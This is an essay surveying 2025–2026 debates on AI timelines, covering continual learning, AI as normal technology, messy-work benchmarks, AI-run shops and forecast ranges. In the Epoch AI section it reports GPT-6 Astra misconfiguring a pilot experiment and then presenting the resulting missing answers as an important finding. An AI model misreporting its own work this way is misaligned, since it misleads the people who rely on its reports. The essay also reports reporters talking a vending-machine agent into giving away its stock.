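Patel thought none of the available substitutes for practice worked well. Users can write better instructions, but he compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending her away at the first mistake, and giving written notes to the next student, who has never touched the instrument. However good the notes get, nobody will play well on a first attempt. Companies can give a model extra reinforcement learning, but then someone has to build practice tasks for each small part of the job, which his editors never needed.

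Models do learn within a session. When Patel rewrote a model's bad paragraphs, its suggestions became good after about four rewrites, but it lost everything it had learned when the session ended. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, extends its sessions by periodically replacing the record with a summary. Patel found that it would then undo a hard-won improvement because the summary left out the reason for it.

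Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that even then companies could automate white-collar work within five years by collecting data on each task. Patel agreed that they could automate many tasks, but thought an AI that can't come to understand its workplace couldn't hold down a job there.

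Patel named two dates at which he would take an even bet:

- 2028 for AI that can do his small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager could in a week, including chasing people for missing invoices.
- 2032 for AI that learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. After six months, an AI video editor would understand his channel and his preferences as well as a human editor would.

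Bricken and his colleague Sholto Douglas expected the tax-filing AI by the end of 2026. Patel doubted it because an agent might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded, and because the internet has far less material on using computers than it has ordinary text. He also thought people underestimate how long it takes to get simple ideas working. Two years passed between GPT-4 and o1, for example, even though training a model on problems with checkable answers sounds easy.

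This bottleneck claim is unusually complete and even includes a test written in advance. Patel gave much less support for the year 2032. He saw no obvious way to add continual learning to current models, but pointed out that seven years is a long time in AI, since GPT-1 had come out only seven years earlier.

Patel was doubtful about the next few years but had very high expectations for the decades after. Unlike people, copies of an AI can pool what they learn. If 10,000 copies of an AI editor each worked one eight-hour day and combined their lessons, they would have 80,000 hours of experience, or about 40 working years. Patel thought such a system could in effect become superintelligent fairly quickly, even without further improvements to its algorithms. He also called superintelligence in 2028 plausible. His probability distribution for the arrival of AGI was very wide and lopsided, with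 the yearly chance falling sharply after 2030, when developers would no longer be able to quadruple their training compute every year.

### Replies in 2025

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, blamed much of the trouble on technique. If a model's suggestions improved after Patel rewrote four paragraphs, he could collect good examples and start every session with them. A coding agent could record the reason for an improvement in the code, as human programmers do. Mowshowitz also thought Patel was comparing unequal investments. An American doctor needs a college degree, medical school and years of residency, while hardly anyone had put comparable effort into adapting an AI to a particular job.

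On taxes, Mowshowitz argued that nearly all computer work breaks into short steps that are easy to check, so an agent doesn't have to wait two hours for feedback. He thought most of the two years before o1 were spent having the idea and committing to it, and only about four months making it work. He was inclined to bet against Patel on both dates.

These fixes work for knowledge that someone can write down, but it is hard to know in advance how much of a job that covers. In a September 2026 episode of Patel's podcast, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), an advertisement for an agent called Grok Bot describes how his team uses it. The agent reads the transcript of a rough cut, suggests edits using a file of Patel's preferences, and proposes clips. If the advertisement is accurate, it is a small piece of evidence that a page of notes helps more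 than the saxophone comparison implies, though a human editor still made the rough cut.

Other readers accepted most of what Patel wrote about learning but disagreed about what followed from it. Kokotajlo expected human-like learning by the end of 2028 rather than Patel's 2032, and called this their only serious disagreement. He argued that automated coding would bring forward discoveries that seemed due in 2032.

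Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, thought people also learn on the job by something like reinforcement learning. In his view, people judge their own work more reliably than AI does and get more out of each attempt, but AI was improving at both. In a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) site, he added that AI would probably automate AI research before it could match the best human learners. He put the computation in a human lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ operations, and expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, over 3,000 times as much. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person from that much computation would be far more capable than any person. Human-like learning may therefore be a much harder milestone than it sounds, and AI could change a great deal before reaching it.

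### The December 2025 essay

Six months later, Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, described how AI companies were spending money on an industry that builds practice environments, where models learn to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. People don't need a special training phase for every program they might use. If models will soon learn on the job as people do, training these skills in advance is a waste of money, and if they won't, AGI isn't close. Patel took the spending as a sign that the companies expected models to go on learning poorly.

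The argument's weak point is the word "soon". Suppose it costs $10 million to train a model in a set of spreadsheet skills, and customers then pay an extra $2 million a month for it. The training pays for itself in five months, so a company that expected human-like learners in two years should still buy it. The spending is evidence of what a company expects only if the payback takes longer than the expected wait. Even then, an unsure company would also buy the training as a hedge.

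Patel did answer a related objection, that it is more efficient to teach a skill once during training than again for every customer. He agreed about browsers and other common tools, but thought most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one workplace. He had been at dinner with a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table said this was a textbook problem and they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed the point, because the next lab prepares its slides differently and the biologist has many other small judgements to make that day. In his view, she is valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each of them.

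Patel also considered, and rejected, the route that Kokotajlo and Greenblatt had described, in which clumsy training produces an AI researcher and copies of it work out how to learn properly. People had been looking for the algorithm behind general intelligence for most of a century, and he found it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn would find it. One commenter on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* replied that such agents would only have to speed up ordinary research enough to do the last 5 to 15 years of work in one to three, which wouldn't require any special insight.

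By then Patel expected companies to release something they would call continual learning in 2026, and he thought it would take another five to ten years to reach human level. He expected AGI, which he defined as the ability to completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, in the next decade or two, slightly later than his June essay suggested. He also defended revising the criteria for AGI. In 2020 he would have been certain that a model as good as Gemini 3 could automate half of knowledge work. Gemini 3 couldn't, so he concluded that his idea of what work requires had been too narrow. He predicted that in 2030, with continual learning much improved, he would be naming some further obstacle. This is an honest and reasonable response to a wrong prediction, but it means that solving continual learning wouldn't have committed him to saying that AGI had arrived.

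### Doubts and debates in 2026

In June 2026 Patel described the bottleneck more precisely. AIs were improving slowly at using computers, even though it is easy to check results such as whether an order went through. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he argued that a task must also be repeatable. A developer can set a thousand agents to work on identical copies of a software project, but Amazon would block a thousand agents sent through its checkout. Someone trying to win a court case or an election gets one attempt, which takes months, and can't rerun it to find out what made the difference. To learn from experience like that, a system has to learn a lot from very few examples.

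He also explained why longer sessions won't be enough. As a model reads, it stores a working record of every token. For Llama 3 70B, an older open model, that record takes 320 kilobytes per token. An hour of video comes to about a million tokens, so an editing assistant built this way would need some 320 gigabytes to store one hour of footage. In training, the same model retained only about 0.075 bits per token, 35 million times less. Lasting learning therefore has to change the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. But changing them takes far more examples than one user provides in a week.

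Patel thought there might be ways for a model to learn on the job. In one, a developer takes a model that has worked with someone for a week and trains a fresh copy, which hasn't seen the record of that week, to make the same predictions. The copy absorbs the lessons without memorising the transcript. He imagined users having something like this by the end of 2027, but didn't give a probability.

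On 7 August, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel still held that no AI could do whole jobs as well as people by leaving itself notes between sessions. Days later he published *Ryan Greenblatt*, a debate with Greenblatt about whether AI would soon automate AI research. Patel, taking the sceptic's side, granted that AI was finding proofs and counterexamples in mathematics, but said it had produced nothing like group theory. He thought AI research needed new ways of thinking too. Greenblatt replied that machine learning is shallow compared with mathematics because its important ideas are quick to explain, and that AI mostly lacked a feel for the details of experiments. His median for full automation of AI research was around 2030 or 2031, and he expected the year after that to bring four or five years' worth of progress at the normal pace. Afterwards, Patel thought Greenblatt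 had made a pretty good case.

In September Patel asked three researchers who build models what the most likely technical reason would be if superintelligence hadn't transformed the world by 2036. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra, said that AI might become extremely good at anything people put into a benchmark or training environment without that ability ever fully carrying over to the real world, and that continual learning might turn out to be extraordinarily hard. He thought this unlikely, because reinforcement learning already seemed to improve models beyond the tasks they trained on.

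John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, described a cycle in which a new model amazes people, they call it AGI, and after a month or so it starts to seem stupid. Each model catches up with people in some areas, and then its remaining weaknesses limit how fast work can go. He said this was why research hadn't sped up dramatically yet. A model may write far more code than a person, but it doesn't make the person a hundred times more productive. Schulman couldn't say how many more cycles there would be.

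Charlie O'Neill, who heads model training at Baseten, wasn't sure that running a million copies of an agent even 0.1% better than every human researcher would overcome any other obstacle, as people imagine. He said it depended on how far the current approach, a transformer plus reinforcement learning, is from the best learner that could run on a chip. If the best learner is a very different kind of system, a million agents refining the current one might not find it.

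None of the three said that automated research had arrived. Schulman's account is the most informative because it describes what was holding him and his colleagues back at the time.

### What changed in November

Earlier in 2026 Patel would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. On 13 November Patel wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years off and possibly only months. By 2030, and plausibly in 2027, AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field. His new argument has four steps:

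1. AI improves very fast at problems whose results can be checked, as it has in mathematics.
2. AI research is mostly made up of such problems.
3. AI will therefore automate AI research, and fit as much progress into one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6.
4. The systems that come out of that year will have the general abilities that today's lack, including the ability to learn a job.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. Toby Ord had pointed out that AI showed very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening up new fields of mathematics. Patel answered that it had solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. Mathematicians mainly want to understand something, so they value a new concept more than a long list of settled conjectures. AI companies want a recipe that trains better models, whether or not anyone understands why it works. Patel thought that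 someone persistent enough could find many such recipes by combining known ideas. Douglas has argued to him that researchers could have invented the transformer two years before they did, because they had already identified its main ingredient, a mechanism called attention.

Patel also cited METR's assessment of Anthropic, along with Anthropic's and OpenAI's own figures. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the top tenth of researchers by usage went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end. The OpenAI figure measures spending, which is weak evidence of what the researchers gained from the agents.

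His views on the individual premises changed much less than his date did:

| | June 2025 | December 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models learn poorly on the job | yes | yes | yes |
| This keeps them from doing whole jobs | yes | yes | yes |
| AI with this weakness could still automate AI research | left open | "super implausible" | yes, within about two years |
| Date | 2032 for human-like learning | AGI in one or two decades | superintelligence by 2030 |

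Only the third of the three premises changed, and the results in mathematics are good evidence for the change. In December Patel assumed that systems unable to learn as a child does could not make great discoveries, but by the autumn they were making them. Those discoveries don't show that the systems can discover how to learn, which may be a different kind of problem from resolving a conjecture. If the first step is established, the conclusion is more likely than not only if each of the other three is about 80% likely, given the ones before it. The conclusion could also come true in some other way.

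### A way round the bottleneck

Some arithmetic shows how Patel could keep the bottleneck and move the date. Suppose human-like learning would take another *T* years at the ordinary pace of research. Automated research arrives after *a* years and makes everything from then on *k* times faster. The wait is then

*a* + (*T* − *a*)/*k*

Measured from the end of 2026, *T* is 6 years if learning on the job would otherwise arrive at the end of 2032, Patel's original date. It is 10 years if learning would otherwise arrive at the end of 2036, about the latest date his December essay suggests.

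| Research automated by | Speed-up | Learning otherwise due in 2032 | Learning otherwise due in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | 5 times | October 2029 | August 2030 |
| End of 2028 | 1.5 times | August 2031 | April 2034 |
| End of 2031 | 5 times | March 2032 | December 2032 |
| End of 2031 | 1.5 times | August 2032 | April 2035 |

In the top row, two people disagree by four years about how hard the learning problem is, but their dates end up only ten months apart. The date when research becomes automatic matters far more. Patel could therefore be right that continual learning is missing, that jobs require it, and that solving it would ordinarily take until 2032, and still be wrong about the date if automated research gets past that bottleneck sooner.

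With a speed-up of 1.5, the same two people are still almost three years apart. The speed-up could be that small if learning research needs long trials in real workplaces, or if experiments need more chips, as Erdil argues.

### Objections to the new argument

On 24 November Patel answered objections from readers. One reader, Jim, wrote that he used AI at work every day and saw nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel agreed and said models were still worse than people at almost everything. He said GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but couldn't be his video editor. He claimed only that models would become very good at AI research, which would then fix their other weaknesses.

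This answers the objection as Jim put it, but AI researchers also learn on the job. Colleagues teach them, over years, much of what they know about deciding what to test and noticing when a result is misleading. Models were still poor at such work in the autumn, when they failed to design useful evaluations for METR. Jim's experience may be a fair guide to that part of AI research.

Cindy Wu raised the harder problem of defining a score that rises only when the model really gets better. Someone has to do this before AI can improve the score, and Wu thought it was most of the work of making AGI. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text kept out of its training, how quickly it masters a video game it has never seen, and whether a model that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. He added that improvements in AI tend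 to be general. Researchers built the transformer for translation, for example, and it turned out to be good at producing images too.

The video-game measure illustrates Wu's worry. The best models already do well at the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, yet by Patel's account today's models can't learn to edit his videos. A longer and richer game would be a better test, but companies would soon train models for that too. In August, Patel had described a more promising measure to Greenblatt, in which an AI builds models that keep improving as they replay the same game. This measures learning from experience directly and takes hours instead of months. Nobody knows whether success at it would carry over to office work.

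Wu also objected that someone has to supply the data. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, had compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because people filtered it better and generated more of it artificially, which machine-learning researchers can do without knowing any other field. That supports Patel on pre-training. But in December he had quoted Millidge on the billions of dollars companies were paying doctors and other experts to write examples for models to learn from, and a study of pre-training data can't show that automated researchers could manage without those experts.

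Patel's own argument from June raises another difficulty, because AI research is only partly repeatable. An agent can run thousands of small training experiments, but no company can afford to repeat its largest training run a thousand times to see which change helped. Greenblatt expects skill at small experiments to transfer to large ones fairly well, though not amazingly well, and the argument depends on that transfer.

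In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Nathan Lambert (2026), who writes about AI research, expected models to become superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years. He thought this would make experiments much easier but wouldn't make the models dramatically different in nature. If he is right, the third step would largely succeed and the fourth would fail. Patel would have much better models but would still need his human editors.

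Mowshowitz, who had thought Patel too cautious in 2025, now worried that some people were going too far. On 18 November he put the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also complained that many of that month's converts were only correcting their failure to change their minds earlier. That criticism is partly fair in Patel's case, because he had read the argument for a way around his bottleneck in the comments on his first essay. But in June 2025 the argument was still a prediction about what AI with poor learning abilities might discover, and by November 2026 there were actual discoveries to support it.

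## AI as normal technology: adoption and messy work

Patel expects automated research to supply whatever AI still lacks. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that even then the economy would take decades to change. They made their case in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI will probably spread the way electricity, the internet and other powerful technologies have, and that people can stay in control of it.

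### From method to institution

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a technical advance to its effects on society into four stages, each with its own speed limit. The examples below come from Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop a new method | Large language models | Unsolved research problems |
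| Innovation | Companies turn the method into products | An AI code editor | Making a capable model reliable and useful |
| Early adoption | People start using the products | Individuals making simple apps | Habits and the time it takes to learn |
| Adaptation | Organisations, laws and norms change | Extremely personalised software | Coordination, regulation and institutional reform |

Factories went through the last stage slowly when they switched to electricity. Owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

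The time needed to build products and reorganise firms can limit how fast AI takes on work, as an invented industry shows. Suppose AI can do 60% of the work, products exist for half of that, and firms with a fifth of the business have reorganised to use them. AI then does 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 6% of the work. A better model that can do 90% of the work would raise this only to 9%, while the original model would reach 18% if firms with three-fifths of the business reorganised. This assumes that a better model doesn't also make products easier to build or firms quicker to reorganise, an assumption most critics dispute.

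In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI often speeds up the wrong part of a job. Earlier software has already sped up many routine steps, so the steps that are still slow tend to be held back by regulation or other outside constraints. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. Gains from faster work may also cancel out in competitive fields such as law, where neither side in a lawsuit is better off if both can file twice as many documents.

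### Early capability, late effects

This argument doesn't depend on AGI being far away. Narayanan and Kapoor predict slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. When GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025 and interest in their essay surged, they wrote that anyone who had moved towards their view because of the disappointment might not quite understand it. Likewise, they wrote, a breakthrough the next day shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view.

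Someone could therefore agree with both them and Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) called Anthropic's newest model "almost" AGI. He defined AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and pointed out that this definition leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

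Narayanan and Kapoor do make some claims about capability. They consider superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They also made the testable predictions that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. But they refuse to describe the world of 2035 or 2045, because they think politics and human choices will decide too much of it. Their reason is defensible, but the refusal leaves readers with few dated predictions to check.

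In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated the position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) and announced a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. They criticise both those who assume superintelligence will remove every obstacle and those who treat today's institutions as fixed and want technology to fit them.

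Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. When told that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, a critic may reply that clinical trials take years, so faster drug discovery won't help much. They think the critic is right about the bottleneck but should also ask whether testing could be faster, for instance by doing more of it in computer simulations. Asking this, unlike dismissing the claim, means treating the obstacle as something people can measure and perhaps remove.

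The new essay also puts more weight on recursive self-improvement, which the 2025 essay barely mentioned. Measuring progress towards it is now first on the authors' research agenda. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and on open-ended ones. This claim is about what AI can do, so it could be false even if they are right about adoption.

### Tests of messy work

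A messy task is open-ended, with unclear goals and slow or ambiguous feedback. Most benchmarks exclude such tasks because they are expensive to grade.

GDPval, a benchmark OpenAI released in September 2025, tests AI on tasks drawn from real jobs. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, and other professionals compared the AI's output with a person's without knowing which was which. They rated the output of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, at least as good as the person's on just under half the tasks. That December, OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2. But each task came with clear instructions and the necessary files, while people at work can spend much of the day finding out what the client wants and who has the right file.

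In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticize GDPval for choosing its fields by their share of the economy. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks from 11 fields where they expect AI to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and deliberately omits government and real estate. That choice is sensible for tracking the best models, but it makes the benchmark less useful for predicting economic effects, because it leaves out the places where Narayanan and Kapoor expect the delays.

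The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, from architecture to video animation. An agent passes a project only if human judges decide that a client would accept its work as at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent passed 2.5% of projects when the index came out. Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 8.3%, and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%. The newer models also had better supporting software, which accounts for part of the rise.

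In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI models on tasks that Epoch AI does regularly, including graphic design and planning research, and marked the results by the standard they apply to colleagues. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to a model. In October the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

Every one of those results would have gone back for revision, so the figure doesn't mean AI could do 65% of the work. Some failures were hard to spot. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models. When asked for a chart in Epoch AI's style, Fable 5.1 included far too much, while a human designer made a simple one.

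*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two scored about the same on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. That gap is a good reason not to infer performance at work from benchmarks.

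Agents do worse on open-ended AI research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that researchers had recently published and the agents had never seen. The agents spent thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, and the best agent achieved 15% of the human method's gain. In a project by Kapoor and colleagues, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers that agents had produced.

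### AI in charge of a shop

Running a business is messier still. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, first tested whether models could do it in simulation. In its Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, finding suppliers, haggling and setting prices. In November 2025 the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, finished with about $5,500. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would have made around $63,000.

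Real customers were harder for the AI to handle. Andon Labs also worked on a real vending machine, which went bankrupt after *Wall Street Journal* reporters talked the AI into giving away its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Andon Labs then put AI agents in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco, with human staff.

The café opened in mid-April 2026 with $21,000 and an agent, Mona, that runs on Google's Gemini. Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, got permits for outdoor tables and opened accounts with wholesalers. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that by mid-May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent over $16,000. Mona had bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some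 days it ordered the bread too late, and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. An Andon Labs employee suggested that old orders had dropped out of the agent's context window, the limited amount of text it can work with at once.

The later results are more informative because some of the early losses were set-up costs. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) found in November that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. At that rate, each customer would have to spend over $20 for the café to match the first month's takings of more than $200 a day. On many days, running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

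The San Francisco shop's agent, Luna, had a similar memory problem. It dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). In September a visiting reporter found no customers. The shop was losing money, though Schäfer reports in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that its employees were satisfied.

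These are two businesses with no comparison group, and plenty of cafés run by people lose money in their first year, so an empty shop doesn't prove that its manager is incompetent. The gloves and the missing bread are better evidence of that, because a person of ordinary competence wouldn't make those mistakes for long. The mistakes also fit Patel's complaint that models don't build up lasting knowledge of a workplace.

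### Whether the gap is narrowing

Kapoor and colleagues believe that the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks is growing. The evidence doesn't settle this, partly because the answer depends on how one measures the gap. Suppose scores on a test of checkable tasks rise from 85% to 95%, while scores on open-ended tasks rise from 2.5% to 15.8%, as they did on the Remote Labor Index. The gap seems to be closing, since the difference in scores shrinks from 82.5 points to 79.2 and the open-ended score grows sixfold. But it also seems to be widening, since failures fall by two-thirds on the checkable tasks and by only 14% on the open-ended ones.

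The messy tests are also too new and change too much to show a trend. Between Epoch AI's October and November reports, the best average rose from 65% to 82%, which would be very fast progress if the two rounds are comparable. OpenAI's model stayed at 65% over the same period. Epoch AI had also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Dropping solved tasks is reasonable when looking for the limits of AI, but it means the tests will keep looking unsolved however good the models get.

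The most direct comparison is METR's 2025 time-horizon study, which rated its longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at about the same rate on messier and less messy ones. A program could score even the messiest of these tasks, so the study provides little evidence about how well models would run a café. A better test would use a fixed, secret set of open-ended tasks, have people do them too, and keep the same graders for several years. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations regularly, but one round can't establish that a gap is growing.

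### More code, fewer releases

The café and the Epoch AI tests provide almost no evidence about slow institutions. In each case the organisation was eager to hand over the work and no regulator stood in the way, but the AI wasn't good enough. Evidence for the later links in the chain has to come from work that AI already does well, and programming is the obvious candidate.

In 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared what programmers did with what they finished. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. The formula used for Erdil's argument gives one possible explanation. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast, the rest of the work goes no faster, and releases come out 1.3 times as fast, then coding must have been about 36% of the work behind a release. Even instant coding would then make releases only about 1.6 times as fast.

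This is rough, because 180% is the top of the measured range and more coding activity doesn't always mean more useful code. Developers may also have put more into each release. But Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this pattern. Someone still has to decide what to build, review it and find people who want it, and AI had not sped up those steps nearly as much.

### Research that needs no customers

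An AI company, however, can invent a method, build a tool and adopt it internally. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on Second Thoughts, contrasts *AI 2027*, in which superintelligence develops in relative isolation in a lab, with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that research depends on feedback from use in the world. If AI can automate its own research, the slow stages of adoption outside the lab may come too late to affect its development.

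In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that self-improvement wouldn't lead to superintelligence because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI are largely outside the system, and a better design can't remove them. They also thought the field was nowhere close to self-improvement. This second claim now looks weaker than the first. METR has estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, which isn't full automation but is hard to describe as nowhere close. Kapoor and colleagues now rely on AI's failures at open-ended research, which are real but could disappear with the next few models.

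Figures from Anthropic give the first answer some support. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that the company said in May that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged. If AI research consisted only of coding and AI did its share instantly, research would go five times as fast. METR's figure for the speedup is about two times. The amount of code written is a crude measure of work done, but the comparison suggests that other steps limit the speed of research even inside a lab.

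The answer is less convincing about what would happen after automated research succeeded. Sufficiently capable AI could start new firms instead of waiting for old ones to reorganise, and Andon Labs' café is a crude early attempt at this. Laws and customers would still slow such firms down, but old habits and office layouts wouldn't. The LessWrong essay *AI is not normal technology* argues that gradual effects at first don't show that AI will keep behaving like past technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if self-improvement succeeds.

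### Revenue

Critics also point to Anthropic's annualised revenue, which the company reported had grown from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to over $5 billion that August. Very few companies have ever grown so fast from that size, and such growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is spreading at the usual speed for a new technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people confuse deployment, which gives users access to a technology, with diffusion, which depends on how much they use it and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT got models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users ran one on a given day. A majority of American doctors said they used AI, but that included transcribing notes. The share asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor also object to a popular chart showing that ChatGPT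 reached 100 million users in two months, because ChatGPT took roughly another year to reach 200 million.

These are good replies to claims about user numbers, though the figures are now old. They are weaker against claims about revenue, since people may try a chatbot out of curiosity but businesses don't usually keep paying for one for that reason. Within the four stages, revenue is strong evidence of early adoption but weak evidence of adaptation, because customers can spend heavily on coding agents before they have learned to release much more software. Rapid growth could also come from a few fields, such as programming, while hospitals and government offices hardly change.

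Patel would blame slow adoption elsewhere on models that can't learn a job, rather than on slow organisations. If that is right, organisations should adopt AI quickly once it can do a piece of work properly. Epoch AI, for example, partly automated its basic charts soon after a model could make them. Kapoor and colleagues point instead to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers but still meet resistance.

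## Toby Ord and Rob Wiblin on wide ranges of dates

Narayanan and Kapoor decline to describe the world of 2035, but the philosopher Toby Ord gives a forecast wide enough to cover both their slow future and Kokotajlo's fast one. Ord forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that is doubling the pace of science and technology. In his essay for Forethought, his median is 2038, and his 80% range is from three to 100 years away.

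He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can usefully plan for walking into it, but they won't agree on when they have entered it. Today's models are arguably already in the cloud's edge, so he prefers to forecast a later point, by which any work on making AI safe has to be finished.

### Why the range is wide

Ord's first argument is that well-informed people in fields as different as machine learning, economics and psychology still disagree. Anyone who gives a narrow range of dates must think there is almost no chance that people whose forecasts fall outside it understand the question better. But when two equally expert people disagree, each should expect the other to be nearer the truth about half the time.

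Ord's second argument is that even forecasters known for early dates give wide ranges. When Ord spoke to Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, in July 2026, Kokotajlo's 80% range ran from nine months to 14 years away. In Epoch AI's 2023 collection of leading forecasts, every 80% range spanned at least 50 years.

Wiblin raised a good doubt about this in 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*. Kokotajlo's group has probably spent much more time modelling early arrival than late arrival, so the late end of its curves may just reflect the group's admission that AGI could take longer. The first argument is sounder, but it doesn't show how much weight each expert deserves.

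A single date also makes for bad plans. In the essay, Ord read Kokotajlo's curve as giving transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. On those figures, a government that prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one. Ord adds that most people think a forecast year is when they can start complaining if nothing has happened.

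His median is 2038, but his forecast makes the years around 2030 the most likely. He gives a 10% chance by about 2029, 20% by 2031 and 50% by 2038. That is roughly three percentage points a year until 2029, then five a year until 2031, four a year until 2038, and less than half a point a year after that.

### Errors that make forecasts too confident

Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, lists 14 errors that Ord often sees. Several lead to hype. For example, people tend to believe that the current benchmark is the last one, as they once did with chess and then Go. In little more than a year, reasoning models went from a few per cent to nearly full marks on AIME, a school mathematics competition, but AI still had much left to master. If each layer of ability takes a year, one more layer means 2027 and ten more mean 2036. Nobody knows how many layers remain, and AI might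 master several at once.

For the same reason, even a perfect extrapolation of METR's time horizons wouldn't give a date, because nobody knows which horizon amounts to AGI. Ord also warns against judging a model by how impressive it seems. He expects the best models to make at least one blatant error in an hour's conversation, and suspects that their errors are becoming harder to spot rather than less frequent.

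Another error is to forecast when companies *could* build AGI instead of when they *will*. If a treaty stopped development in 2029, a "could" forecaster would never have to admit being wrong. Wiblin defended "could" forecasts and said they give the deadline for deciding whether to go ahead. Both kinds are useful, but forecasters need to say which kind they are making.

Ord thinks AGI could easily be more than a decade away. Growth in computing power will probably slow around 2030, and developers have already trained models on most of what people have written. Training by trial and error doesn't suit most work, since an AI learning to run a café that way might have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones first. People may also decide to stop developing AGI, and Ord thinks that possibility alone gives at least a 10% chance of no AGI by 2040.

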